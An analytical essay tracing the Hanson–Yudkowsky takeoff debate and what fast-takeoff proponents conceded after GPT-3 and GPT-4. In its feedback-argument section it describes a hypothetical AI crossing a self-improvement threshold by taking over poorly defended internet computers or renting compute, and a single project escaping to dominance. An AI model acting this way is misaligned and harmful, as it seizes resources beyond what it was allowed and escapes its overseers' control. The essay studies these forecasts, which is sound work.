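# What Fast-Takeoff Proponents Conceded About Language Models, 2020 to 2025

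## What fast-takeoff proponents expected before GPT-3

AI takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far above it. The online glossary entry *AI Takeoff* describes the end point as a superintelligent system capable enough to control the fate of civilization. Some researchers expect a slow or soft takeoff, lasting years, in which weaker systems transform the world first. Others expect a fast or hard takeoff, lasting hours to months, with little warning in earlier systems. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that a slow takeoff would let people test AIs slightly below human level, watch how they respond and bring governments in, so they would not have to get everything right ahead of time. In a fast takeoff, they would not have much warning.

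The best-known proponents of a fast takeoff work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Nate Soares became its executive director in 2015. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call Yudkowsky the central figure of a safety community that has no central argument. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff because he expected an intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next one come sooner. The nickname for this is FOOM.

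A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next piece of text. It can then write, answer questions or produce computer code. Scaling means making a model more capable by adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping much the same design. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "stack more layers". After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, Yudkowsky and several people with similar views said publicly that some things had gone differently than they had expected. How much they conceded depends on their earlier expectations, most of which are on record from 2008.

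### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts that MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its own tools to improve its tools in private until it can burst out and take over most industries. His real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team built early versions of the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Hanson thought that if any small group should have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, it was Engelbart's, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which a large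 community of builders and users accumulates. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never fed back strongly enough into the thing doing the inventing.

Hanson objected to locality, the claim that one project would shoot ahead while everybody else stood still, rather than to speed. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition, some time in the next century and lasting several years, to a world growth rate two or three orders of magnitude higher. He expected the first such change to come from emulations of human brains. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast" and Hanson to "local".

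Yudkowsky argued for locality on the grounds that AIs would have difficulty sharing what they learn. Two AIs with different designs store knowledge in incompatible forms. Even two copies of one program that learn about apples separately end up with concepts in what are effectively different languages. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 sometimes imported raw data but did not buy finished knowledge and plug it in. An AI that improved itself would therefore keep to itself both the improvement and the further gains it made possible. Hanson replied that visionaries always take incompatible approaches and that commercial developers work much harder at common standards. He argued that groups that share improvements rarely lose to loners who start from scratch.

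The dispute about sharing rested on a disagreement about what a mind consists of. Hanson divided a system into its architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and its content, meaning its many small modular ones. If AI improves mostly through better content, the whole industry may grow quickly, but it is hard to see how one project could pull far ahead. If it improves through architecture, a single group with the right ideas might do so. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by about a million. He considered that nowhere near enough to take over the world, and he saw no sign of such a dense sequence in AI research. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insight. He thought a well-designed mind would need far less data than people supposed.

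Language models fit neither Yudkowsky's nor Hanson's view well. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that one could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and general learning methods trained on raw text have since achieved a great deal. But that text is itself an enormous stock of human content, which Hanson had insisted AI would have to inherit. A commenter under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, also gave each man partial credit. The commenter favored Yudkowsky on sharing, because developers mostly retrain systems without reusing anything, and Hanson on human content, because the systems then causing excitement relied so heavily on imitating human experts. The same commenter thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions.

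Hanson and Yudkowsky initially disagreed about how fast a takeoff Yudkowsky was predicting. Hanson thought he meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in about a week (sixty doublings is actually about eighteen orders of magnitude). Yudkowsky said this did not sound right. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it obtained molecular nanotechnology, and then improve further. A day later he wrote that his core argument did not require a one-week FOOM and would hold even if the FOOM took two years. He measured time in steps of a 2 GHz processor. A week is about 10^15 steps, two years about 10^17, and a century about 10^19, so periods that humans call short and long differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Hanson objected that if a two-year FOOM became visible after one year,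 the world might have a year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

In this exchange, Yudkowsky was already prepared in 2008 to defend a takeoff of two years, which is longer than the hours to months that people usually mean by "fast". Evidence against a one-week takeoff is therefore weak evidence against his position, but evidence against secrecy or a single runaway project bears on it directly.

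Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. They debated again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. In *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson (2011) reported that the audience vote was 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for himself afterwards, and added that contrarians usually win such debates. In a later conversation summarized by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, Hanson still held that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

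### The feedback argument

Yudkowsky explained the feedback loop using the example of a bond. Someone who spends the interest every year collects money at a constant rate, for a total of y = m·t. Buying more bonds with the interest turns the output into an input, which changes the equation to dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially, as e^(m·t).

He argued that human progress contains a good deal of such reinvestment but leaves out one level. Natural selection built the brain, the brain produces knowledge, and knowledge helps people find more knowledge, but no discovery has rewritten the brain's own circuitry. Programmers might ask a capable AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, which looks like any other problem. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, the AI can install the new one in itself and approach the next problem with a better mind.

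Whether a self-improvement loop explodes depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At k = 0.9994, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the chain reaction dies out. At k = 1.0006, the reaction keeps growing until something outside stops it. The underlying process is equally smooth in both cases, which is why he thought gradual improvement in an AI could lead to an abrupt change in what it does.

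He also listed ways an AI could improve suddenly without rewriting itself. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might pass the threshold by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting more computers. Computers also perform serial steps far faster than neurons, which fire perhaps a hundred times a second, so once somebody found the right algorithm, high-grade thought would suddenly run at computer speed.

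Yudkowsky looked to evolution for evidence that returns do not fall off before human level. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Selection worked without insight and at roughly constant pressure, yet it did not need a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power to produce a human. He saw no "speed bumps" along the way. He also argued that human thinking has many obvious flaws and that correcting them alone would take an AI well past human level. Hanson was not persuaded, writing that one can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

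"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), a technical report that closes the debate book, is the most systematic version of the argument. In it, Yudkowsky argues that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more cognitive labor humans or AIs gain by spending it on bigger computers, faster computers or better algorithms. If the returns stay high over a long stretch, intelligence explodes, and if they drop quickly, the process fizzles. As evidence about the returns, he discusses hominid evolution, the record of chess programs and Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). He then proposes that each side write down its assumptions as explicit curves, to show which ones were already inconsistent with history. He left that task as a set of open problems, so the report gives reasons to think the curve may be steep but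 includes no measured curve.

The missing numbers were a weakness from the start. Hanson objected that dozens of factors normally grow together, with several loops among them, and that the sum is usually ordinary exponential growth. Anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up, and leaves out diminishing returns, can get an explosion on paper. Readers of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* raised a related point. He had written that he did not believe any mathematics could predict the trajectory, but also that a law of diminishing returns exactly suited to a soft takeoff was unlikely. One reader asked how he could assert the second if he could not do the first. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the trajectory was like predicting exactly where an asteroid will go, while judging a soft takeoff unlikely was like estimating the size of the keyhole the asteroid must pass through to hit the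 Earth. Another reader pointed out that the constant m in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and that nothing in the equation distinguishes fast growth from slow. That objection seems right about the equation. The keyhole argument also needs an assumption about which growth rates are likely, and Yudkowsky based his on the general observation that human-sized conditions are rare in the universe.

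### Five separate expectations

The fast-takeoff view contains at least five expectations, though people often accept or reject it as a whole. An observation may be strong evidence against one expectation and have little bearing on the others.

(1) General AI needs new insight, not only scaling. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the difficulty of creating "a real cognitive level is what stops modern-day humans from creating AI". By the cognitive level he meant the hidden algorithms that do the thinking, as opposed to the knowledge they work on. He did not think hardware was the obstacle. He suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996, might run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's, if someone knew how to write it. But nobody in the debate wrote outright that scaling a known method must fail. Yudkowsky's "major nightmare scenario" was a FOOM that began with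 programmers who had only partial insight, or no fundamental insight, and he called AI built on shallow insights the default case. He expected these programmers to need good tricks, and a full theory only if the result was to be safe.

(2) Generality arrives nearly whole once a core is complete. Generality here means competence across many tasks for which nobody specifically built or trained the system, and the core is the set of mental operations supposed to produce it. The idea has roots in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002), which describes general intelligence as "a complex supersystem of interdependent internally specialized processes". The earliest clear source is *Hard Takeoff*, which describes "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky inferred this from the gap between chimpanzees and humans but called it "only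 a light suggestion", since the two lineages had been apart long enough for many small changes to add up. A day later he was firmer, writing that an AI with humanlike performance in biology research and nothing else seemed about as plausible as a global economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought anything that could replace a person in one such job would be able to learn many others.

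(3) AI crosses the near-human range quickly. This range runs from a weak human performer to the best ones. Yudkowsky elsewhere illustrated how narrow he thought it was by placing a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a long scale of minds. He put the forecast most clearly in the debate on 3 December 2008, writing in a parenthesis that an AI that rewrites itself should not climb from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop, because "[t]he upward slope in this region is supposed to be very steep!" The exchange contains no explicit forecast of a quick crossing for systems that human researchers improve from outside. Yudkowsky allowed that researchers might push such a system along fairly smoothly "even all the way up to average-human capability", though he thought this less likely and said it would count against him to some degree. His remark under *Hard Takeoff*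 that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole" is a different forecast, because it is about how fast AI improves and specifies no level of ability.

(4) Self-improvement then takes over. This is the oldest of the five. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky asked "what happens when computers are doing the research?", given that computing power already doubled every eighteen months. By 2008 he found the question "horrifyingly naive" in its details but kept the principle: "The future contains a feedback loop that the past does not." He placed the turning point where an AI becomes able to do AI theory, or somewhat before. He said his analysis would be refuted if programmers pushed an AI that does little self-modification to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then to mildly superhuman, and it kept improving smoothly, with no explosion.

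(5) One system gets far ahead. Yudkowsky first defined FOOM as "a fast, local increase in capability", and two days later he wrote that what went FOOM would likely be "a single coherent cognitive system". His best guess was that Hanson instead expected many AIs, each at or above human level only in the domain its makers had trained it for, which would trade knowledge and skills and grow together as an economy. Yudkowsky added this outcome to the list of things that should not happen.

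Some of these expectations depend on others. The fifth requires something like the fourth, since a project without a feedback loop has no obvious way to get far ahead of its rivals. The first could be wrong without the others being wrong, because the loop Yudkowsky described could still begin if scaling alone produced an AI able to do AI research.

### What he thought of neural networks

Because language models are neural networks, Yudkowsky's early remarks about them have attracted more attention than anything he said to Hanson. The main source is his post "Logical or Connectionist AI?", published on 17 November 2008. Connectionists build networks of simple connected units that learn from examples, while the older tradition, "good old-fashioned AI", programmed computers with logical rules and facts. Yudkowsky scorned people outside the field for offering neural networks as the bold new alternative.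 He said they got this idea from a successful marketing campaign "thirty goddamned years ago", and that networks had also been failing to produce real AI for thirty years.

He criticized a style of argument in which someone notes that logical systems have failed, presents neural networks as their opposite, and treats every failure of one as a point for the other. There are many more than two ways to design an AI, so the failure of one is no reason to favor another. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, a notice that reintroduced the post to later readers, likewise describes the two approaches as "just two different designs out of many possible ones".

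It is disputed whether Yudkowsky also meant that neural networks would not work. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the researcher Quintin Pope cited a post from this period as an explanation of why Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks. Pope immediately added that, more precisely, the post dismisses one analogy with the brain as a reason to expect this. A critic replied that Pope was misrepresenting the argument.

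The posts support both readings. Yudkowsky said that the thirty years of failure did not justify any particular conclusion, and he thought the mathematics of training a network deeper than the syllogisms of logical AI. He flatly predicted that old-fashioned AI would not yield general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon. He made no such prediction about networks, and this contrast is probably the best evidence for the milder reading. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", posted three weeks later, he mainly objected to people praising networks for working in ways nobody understood. He argued that builders who did not know how their AI worked could not foresee anything good coming of it.

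Yudkowsky, however, told a reader of the November post, "I'm no fan of neurons". When a stranger asked whether he used neural networks in his own work, he replied "emphatically not". The December post listed five ways people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence. The first was to buy a supercomputer that matched the brain's operations per second and run the most advanced neural-network algorithms on it. Yudkowsky granted that two others, copying the brain from detailed scans and evolving an AI by brute force, would eventually work. He did not say the same of the supercomputer, though he described belief in each of the five as "not necessarily false".

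So he thought neural networks were unpromising and expected progress to come mostly from understanding, but he did not forecast that neural networks would fail. This is enough to support the claim that language models surprised him, but these texts are not definite enough to show that the models refuted a prediction.

### "Discontinuity" and what counts as a concession

By 2018 critics had restated the issue as whether to expect a discontinuity, a jump in capability well above the earlier trend. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano, who favored a slow takeoff, published arguments against expecting one. MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded with a post of short remarks from Yudkowsky and Soares, titled *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*. Yudkowsky thanked Grace for raising the level of the debate and asked her to spell out more of the steps. Bensinger reported that Soares had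 found the label "discontinuity" usually accompanied misinterpretations of his position.

Soares expected people to try to build AI in many different ways. In his view, each system follows a path of construction and learning that a curve can describe fairly well, and some of these curves will be very steep early on. Google's search engine, for example, went very quickly from not working to working at least a little. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered several board games, had no great jump in its learning curve, but it was more than its predecessor AlphaGo with extra training. Its designers had taken the architecture apart and rebuilt it, and the new system learned at a qualitatively faster rate. Soares thought that a new system would sometimes "blow past the entire edifice of human knowledge in an afternoon" shortly after it came online. He also expected self-rewriting systems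 to gain intelligence in leaps, but the central disagreement was whether early general AI would improve mainly through existing systems moving up their curves or through new systems on steeper ones.

Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the system before it, and that a jump within a single training run would matter only if it led to that. Her definition covers Soares's afternoon scenario, so the two were closer on the meaning of the word than Bensinger's caveat suggests. Yudkowsky had used the word freely in 2008, when he expected "a discontinuity at the point where the AI understands how to do AI theory". The clarification still affects what counts as evidence. A smooth learning curve within one model doesn't count against Soares's view, but a long series of models built from much the same recipe, each moderately better than the last,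 would count against it if the series reached general AI before any newer, faster-improving system did.

Soares was correcting a description of his view. He did not say that events had contradicted it, so his comment is not a concession, even if it may sound like a retreat from "discontinuity". People concede something only when they acknowledge that an observation went against an expectation they already held. A critic's claim that MIRI has been refuted is therefore not a concession by MIRI. Surprise at a new model is not enough either, unless the person had earlier made a statement that led them to expect something else. The expectations are also separable, so someone who acknowledges evidence against one may still hold the others.

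## GPT-3 and the claim that its generality supported fast takeoff

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2 and roughly ten times as many as any earlier language model. Apart from its size, little about it was new. The design dated from 2018, and OpenAI trained it on a large collection of text from the internet. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on what the model implied, Gwern admitted to having thought that the gains from size were already tailing off and that going much beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 passed that size, and its prediction error still fell along much the same curve as that of far smaller models.

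GPT-3's few-shot learning surprised people. To make an earlier language model do a particular job, researchers usually trained it further on many examples of that job, which changed its parameters. A user of GPT-3 could instead specify the job without changing the parameters, just by putting a handful of examples into the prompt, the text that the model continues.

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, GPT-3 used an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single completed example of the task. The prompt defined a "whatpu" as a small, furry animal native to Tanzania and gave a sentence about travelers in Africa who saw some very cute whatpus. It then defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, and ended where the next sample sentence should go. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and "started doing these crazy farduddles".

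Such skills did not all grow smoothly with size. Given a few worked sums in the prompt, OpenAI's versions with up to 6.7 billion parameters got fewer than 20% of two-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got more than half right, and the full model got all of them, along with over 80% of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of its three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had probably not memorized the answers, although a simple search could miss sums written out in words. Gwern pointed out that researchers had forecast quite well how prediction error would fall but had not foreseen the ability to pick up new tasks. People on either side of the takeoff debate could therefore find support in GPT-3, either in the smooth fall in error or in the skills that appeared unexpectedly.

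### The statement of July 2020

OpenAI gave a limited number of people access to GPT-3 that summer, and in one demonstration it apparently wrote a functioning app from a short prompt. Yudkowsky responded on Twitter in July 2020, noting that nobody had trained GPT-3 on this problem specifically. He claimed "this case and trend" as "a substantial victory of my model over @robinhanson's model", and asked whether Hanson disputed which of the two models the evidence favored. The statement contains no forecast about takeoff and no admission of error.

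Yudkowsky did not state the steps of this inference, but they can be found in the 2008 debate. Hanson had expected capable AI to consist of many modest parts, built by different firms for different purposes. On that view, a system that writes apps should contain parts made for writing apps. Yudkowsky had expected a good architecture to acquire many skills by itself. GPT-3 has one uniform design with no component for programming, and it learned to program from whatever code and tutorials were in its training text. That is less surprising on Yudkowsky's view than on Hanson's, so an observer should move some way toward Yudkowsky's view, even if Yudkowsky himself had thought the result unlikely.

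A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong set out at greater length how they thought Yudkowsky's reasoning went. They wrote that GPT-3 could produce an app although it was a relatively unstructured model with no explicit representation of app-writing, and added, "We didn't expect this." In their account, two conclusions followed. The first was that capability and generality rise very rapidly with more computing power or minor improvements to the algorithm, so there will eventually be a relatively abrupt switch to a new mode of growth, when models scale all the way to general intelligence. The second was that people can get useful, goal-directed behavior out of a system without any robust guarantee that it shares their values.

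None of this is in Yudkowsky's statement. "We didn't expect this" is the commenter's sentence, and it can't count as a concession by Yudkowsky.

The commenter's step from generality to an abrupt switch is also the weakest part of the argument. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition from the debate in which a "fast" increase takes weeks or hours. An app that GPT-3 wrote from a prompt shows how widely the model's training carried over, but not how long it will take to get from human to superhuman ability. The scaling curve, if anything, suggests a slower process. It is roughly a power law, so each further equal cut in error requires a larger multiple of computing power than the one before. Rapid progress along such a curve depends on somebody paying for that computing power, unless models learn to do AI research along the way.

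### Hanson's side of the score

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been through a similar exchange in October 2017, over the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It used a single neural network, learned without human games, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side, because DeepMind had built a better player after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, the sort of accumulated content that Hanson thought would hold back a sudden advance. Hanson replied with *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky's argument left open the question in that title, how much a simple program for one game shows about the complexity of a general mind. Yudkowsky had granted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

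GPT-3 narrowed that gap, since the same network handled translation, arithmetic, anagrams and code. But it also undercut the strongest part of the 2017 argument, which was that AlphaGo Zero played better without human knowledge. GPT-3 learned everything it could do from text that people wrote. This supports Hanson, even though no market of specialized firms packaged the text.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel thought Hanson's side of the central dispute with Yudkowsky "seems to fit better" with the past decade, because huge amounts of computing power and data had been central to progress since their debate. In that debate, Yudkowsky had described his usual scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with some deep new insights writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson had told him that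 he was underrating computing power and content. Garfinkel was arguing against trusting Yudkowsky's forecasts too much, and he said openly that he had picked unflattering examples.

Garfinkel did not think Hanson was entirely right, however. Hanson had plainly not imagined anything like deep learning either, and he had praised Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel also found Yudkowsky's views more reasonable than Hanson's in some other respects.

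Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, and he took this as a sign that a mind need not be very complicated. In a footnote, Garfinkel found it quite plausible that about ten million lines of code could be enough to train a system with a person's abilities, but he asked why computing power, rather than insight, could not still be the main bottleneck. A simple program can still need enormous computing power, as GPT-3 did. Its simplicity therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of how complicated intelligence is, but not his view of what it takes to build it.

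### "The Eliezer side of Eliezer"

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued against Hanson. He made the remark in early September, in an online chat with a group of mostly anonymous guests. MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked how likely a hard takeoff really was, and doubted that GPT and similar systems would easily lead to very quick self-improvement. Yudkowsky answered that reality had "proved way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the spectrum between him and Hanson.

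His next sentence is a full concession. He wrote that it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" to him how little architectural complexity systems needed to generalize, and how fast they scaled with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system up to "interesting human+ levels" without self-improvement or "other of the old tricks that I thought would be necessary". He added that this made it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any FOOM began.

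He had used the same image before GPT-3 existed. In the 2017 post he said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost a bet against its rapid progress. He wrote that reality had taken "a more extreme position than I did" on the spectrum between him and Hanson. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that the contest was no longer interesting, and he remarked that one evidently did not need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM. He first drew the lesson from a game-playing system that did not learn from human text, and later extended it to deep learning in general.

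A spectrum has only one dimension, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about several things, including how complicated a capable AI must be, the relative importance of insight and resources, how much AI would inherit from human knowledge, and whether one project could leave the rest behind. Reality did turn out to be beyond Yudkowsky's position on the complexity of the design, but it was nearer to Hanson's on resources and human knowledge. Another LessWrong commenter called Yudkowsky's description "quite misleading" for this reason, and thought the success of deep learning was mostly orthogonal to the axis and contradicted both men in different ways. That seems the better description, at least for language models.

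Yudkowsky discussed his mistake at more length with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in one of the conversations MIRI arranged in late 2021. In their account, he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson, and he missed that Hanson's objections could fail earlier, through rapid scaling and generalization "in a more boring way". The idea of making progress on a problem by throwing 10,000 of Google's AI chips at it was not well known in 2008. Yudkowsky blamed himself for paying too much attention to an audience that nodded along with Hanson, and too little to how reality might differ from his own view in the direction opposite to Hanson's.

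Ngo wasn't satisfied with the idea that the old argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He said it had relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would come along to make self-improvement less relevant, and that with this premise included, the argument was simply incorrect. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and added that one should learn to state such premises aloud. But he also said he had always presented self-improvement as the way an AI would go much further once it had got far enough, "not the way AI would scale to human-level generality". This seems slightly at odds with his remark in the September chat about tricks he had thought necessary, and the two are consistent only if "human+" there meant clearly above human level. His 2008 texts mostly support his account, since in them the feedback loop starts when an AI can do AI theory.

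### What he said of GPT-3 in 2021

In a later conversation of the series, Ngo asked how much GPT-3's "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities supported Paul Christiano's slow-takeoff view over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky called these abilities "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he thought was close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei had led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Yudkowsky gave him the credit because Amodei seemed to have made something like a prediction in advance.

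The evidence did not convince Yudkowsky that scaling the same design to 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and training it on 10^13 samples would produce human-equivalent performance. He had "specific ideas" for reaching general AI that went beyond stacking more layers, but he would not say what they were. He argued that publishing a true theory of how to build general AI does the world a disservice, and that a false theory can't support a sound argument. That may be a good reason not to share his ideas, but it means outsiders can't evaluate them.

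In the September chat, Yudkowsky had given one hint of what he thought was missing. He said that AlphaZero and its successor MuZero scale with more computing power and that GPT-3 "doesn't scale", so he expected a general AI to look more like MuZero. Taken literally, this contradicts the surprise he expressed in the same chat at how fast such systems scale. He probably meant that nobody could make a trained GPT-3 think better by giving it more computing power for a single problem, as one can with a program that searches through moves. Ngo made a similar point about neural networks in general. Yudkowsky answered that designs that have trouble using more computing power are, for that reason, likely to be replaced by better ones before general intelligence becomes practical.

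Much of the conversation compared GPT-3 with a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence. Yudkowsky considered the model far below such a person. He said it had "a real breadth advantage" in some areas, but he thought the breadth mattered little because the model lacked depth. He said a 10th-percentile adult, if paid well enough, could learn to multiply six-digit numbers, which GPT-3 could not do. Ngo proposed a test in which the person studies an economics textbook for a month and then competes with the model at answering questions on inflation and prices. Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair, since GPT-3 had learned to imitate internet arguments and had never studied from textbooks in that way. Ngo then asked about a future "GPT-N" that could hold its own in debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said it could do that with no ability to do science, if other people had already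 made its points online.

In notes that he and Yudkowsky discussed in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo described a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to thinking, rather than a sharp contrast between them. He expected AI to become superhuman at theorem-proving, programming and many kinds of research along the way. Yudkowsky accepted some of this. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem.

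He made his clearest remark about GPT-4 in his exchange with Christiano in the same series, where he wrote that he "would not be terribly surprised" if benchmark results stayed on trend but GPT-4 did not seem very much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He compared this with Moore's Law, saying that people had kept the graphs looking steady by changing the axes, while home computers got much faster in the 1990s but hardly did in the 2010s. A reader replied that prediction error could hardly keep falling on schedule with no gain in apparent intelligence unless something very odd was true of language or the models. The reader added that graphics chips and phones had kept improving rapidly.

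Yudkowsky was naming an outcome his view allowed, which is weaker than predicting it. When Christiano pressed him for something firmer, he guessed that a network of GPT-3's size probably already contained enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if someone found the right way to train it. He wrote that such a translator might not need a new architecture, though he suspected that going beyond GPT-3 "in other ways" might require one. He gave no date. Christiano did not find the guess surprising either, so it did little to distinguish their views.

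### Whether the surprise and the support can both hold

Yudkowsky thus admitted surprise at the method and still counted the result as evidence for his side. This is consistent, because evidence favors whichever view gave it the higher probability. Suppose, for illustration, that Hanson's view gave a 1% chance of a system like GPT-3 by 2020, Yudkowsky's gave 5%, and Amodei's gave 50%. GPT-3 then multiplies the odds of Yudkowsky's view against Hanson's by five, although neither man expected it. It also divides the odds of Yudkowsky's view against Amodei's by ten, a loss that a comparison with Hanson alone leaves out.

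By 2021 Yudkowsky was making the wider comparison himself when he credited Amodei. He also told Christiano that it was not enough to call GPT-3 unsurprising afterwards, and that one had to say so in advance. The same rule limits his own claim of victory. When Ngo asked for predictions he had made between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it became general, he answered "not especially that come to mind", and said his model did not usually allow such predictions.

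GPT-3 counts most clearly against the expectation that general AI needs new insight as well as scaling. Yudkowsky kept a narrower version of this view, that scaling yields more than he had thought but something further is still missing. That was reasonable in 2021, since GPT-3 was not a general AI. But anyone who holds this view can narrow it again after each new model, unless they say beforehand where the gains from scaling will stop. Yudkowsky came closest to doing so in his remark about a model 1,700 times larger, but he said only that the evidence had not persuaded him.

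The expectation that generality arrives nearly whole is harder to judge, because it combines two ideas. One is that a mind acquires many skills through shared machinery, so nobody has to build each one separately. The July 2020 statement rests on this idea, and GPT-3 is good evidence for it. The other is that broad competence comes late, when "the last gear" is in place. This is harder for Yudkowsky to reconcile with GPT-3, which was broad while still, by his own account, far less capable than a 10th-percentile human.

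Yudkowsky could answer that this breadth was shallow and that real generality was still to come. But the more he discounts GPT-3's breadth, the less it can have supported his view in 2020. At most he can claim that even shallow learning carried over to new tasks better than Hanson's picture would suggest. That is probably right, but a fast takeoff also requires the late jump. He argued separately for the jump, saying that complicated systems often contain thresholds, that human history had at least one, and that people imagine a smooth path for AI only because they do not yet know how it will develop. Ngo replied that humans would do whatever AI could not yet do, and so smooth out its effects. Soares, who was moderating, suspected that the disagreement depended on how useful the "shallow" abilities would become before dangerous ones appeared, and GPT-3 was too weak to settle that.

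## GPT-4 and how far scaling was expected to go

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. While discussing science with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky had imagined a headline the next morning announcing that GPT-4 had begun to write reasonable papers that were actually correct. He was "pretty sure that exact thing doesn't happen". He then considered a GPT-5 with GPT-3's architecture but more layers and more training, and his answer was still largely "nope". He discussed the subject again on the podcast Bankless in early 2023. According to a reader's summary under *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thought that current machine-learning methods would not scale to general AI, though the money flowing into the field might lead to a method that did.

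### The admission to Lex Fridman

Later in March, Yudkowsky appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. GPT models are transformers, a 2017 design made of many similar layers, each working on the output of the one before. Yudkowsky recalled that he used to say that just stacking more of these layers would not get "all the way to AGI". He said GPT-4 was "past where I thought this paradigm" would go, and that one should notice when that happens and say "oops, I guess I was incorrect". When Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong, he said yes.

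This is his plainest concession, because he states what he expected, what he saw and what he got wrong. But GPT-4 did not contradict the claim he remembered making, that stacking layers would not lead all the way to general AI, since he did not consider GPT-4 clearly general. It had passed some lower limit he had in mind, but he had never written a list of what the method could not do. He came closest when he told Christiano that GPT-4 might not seem much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. He therefore conceded more than a critic could have proved from his writings, but nobody else can tell how far GPT-4 exceeded his expectations.

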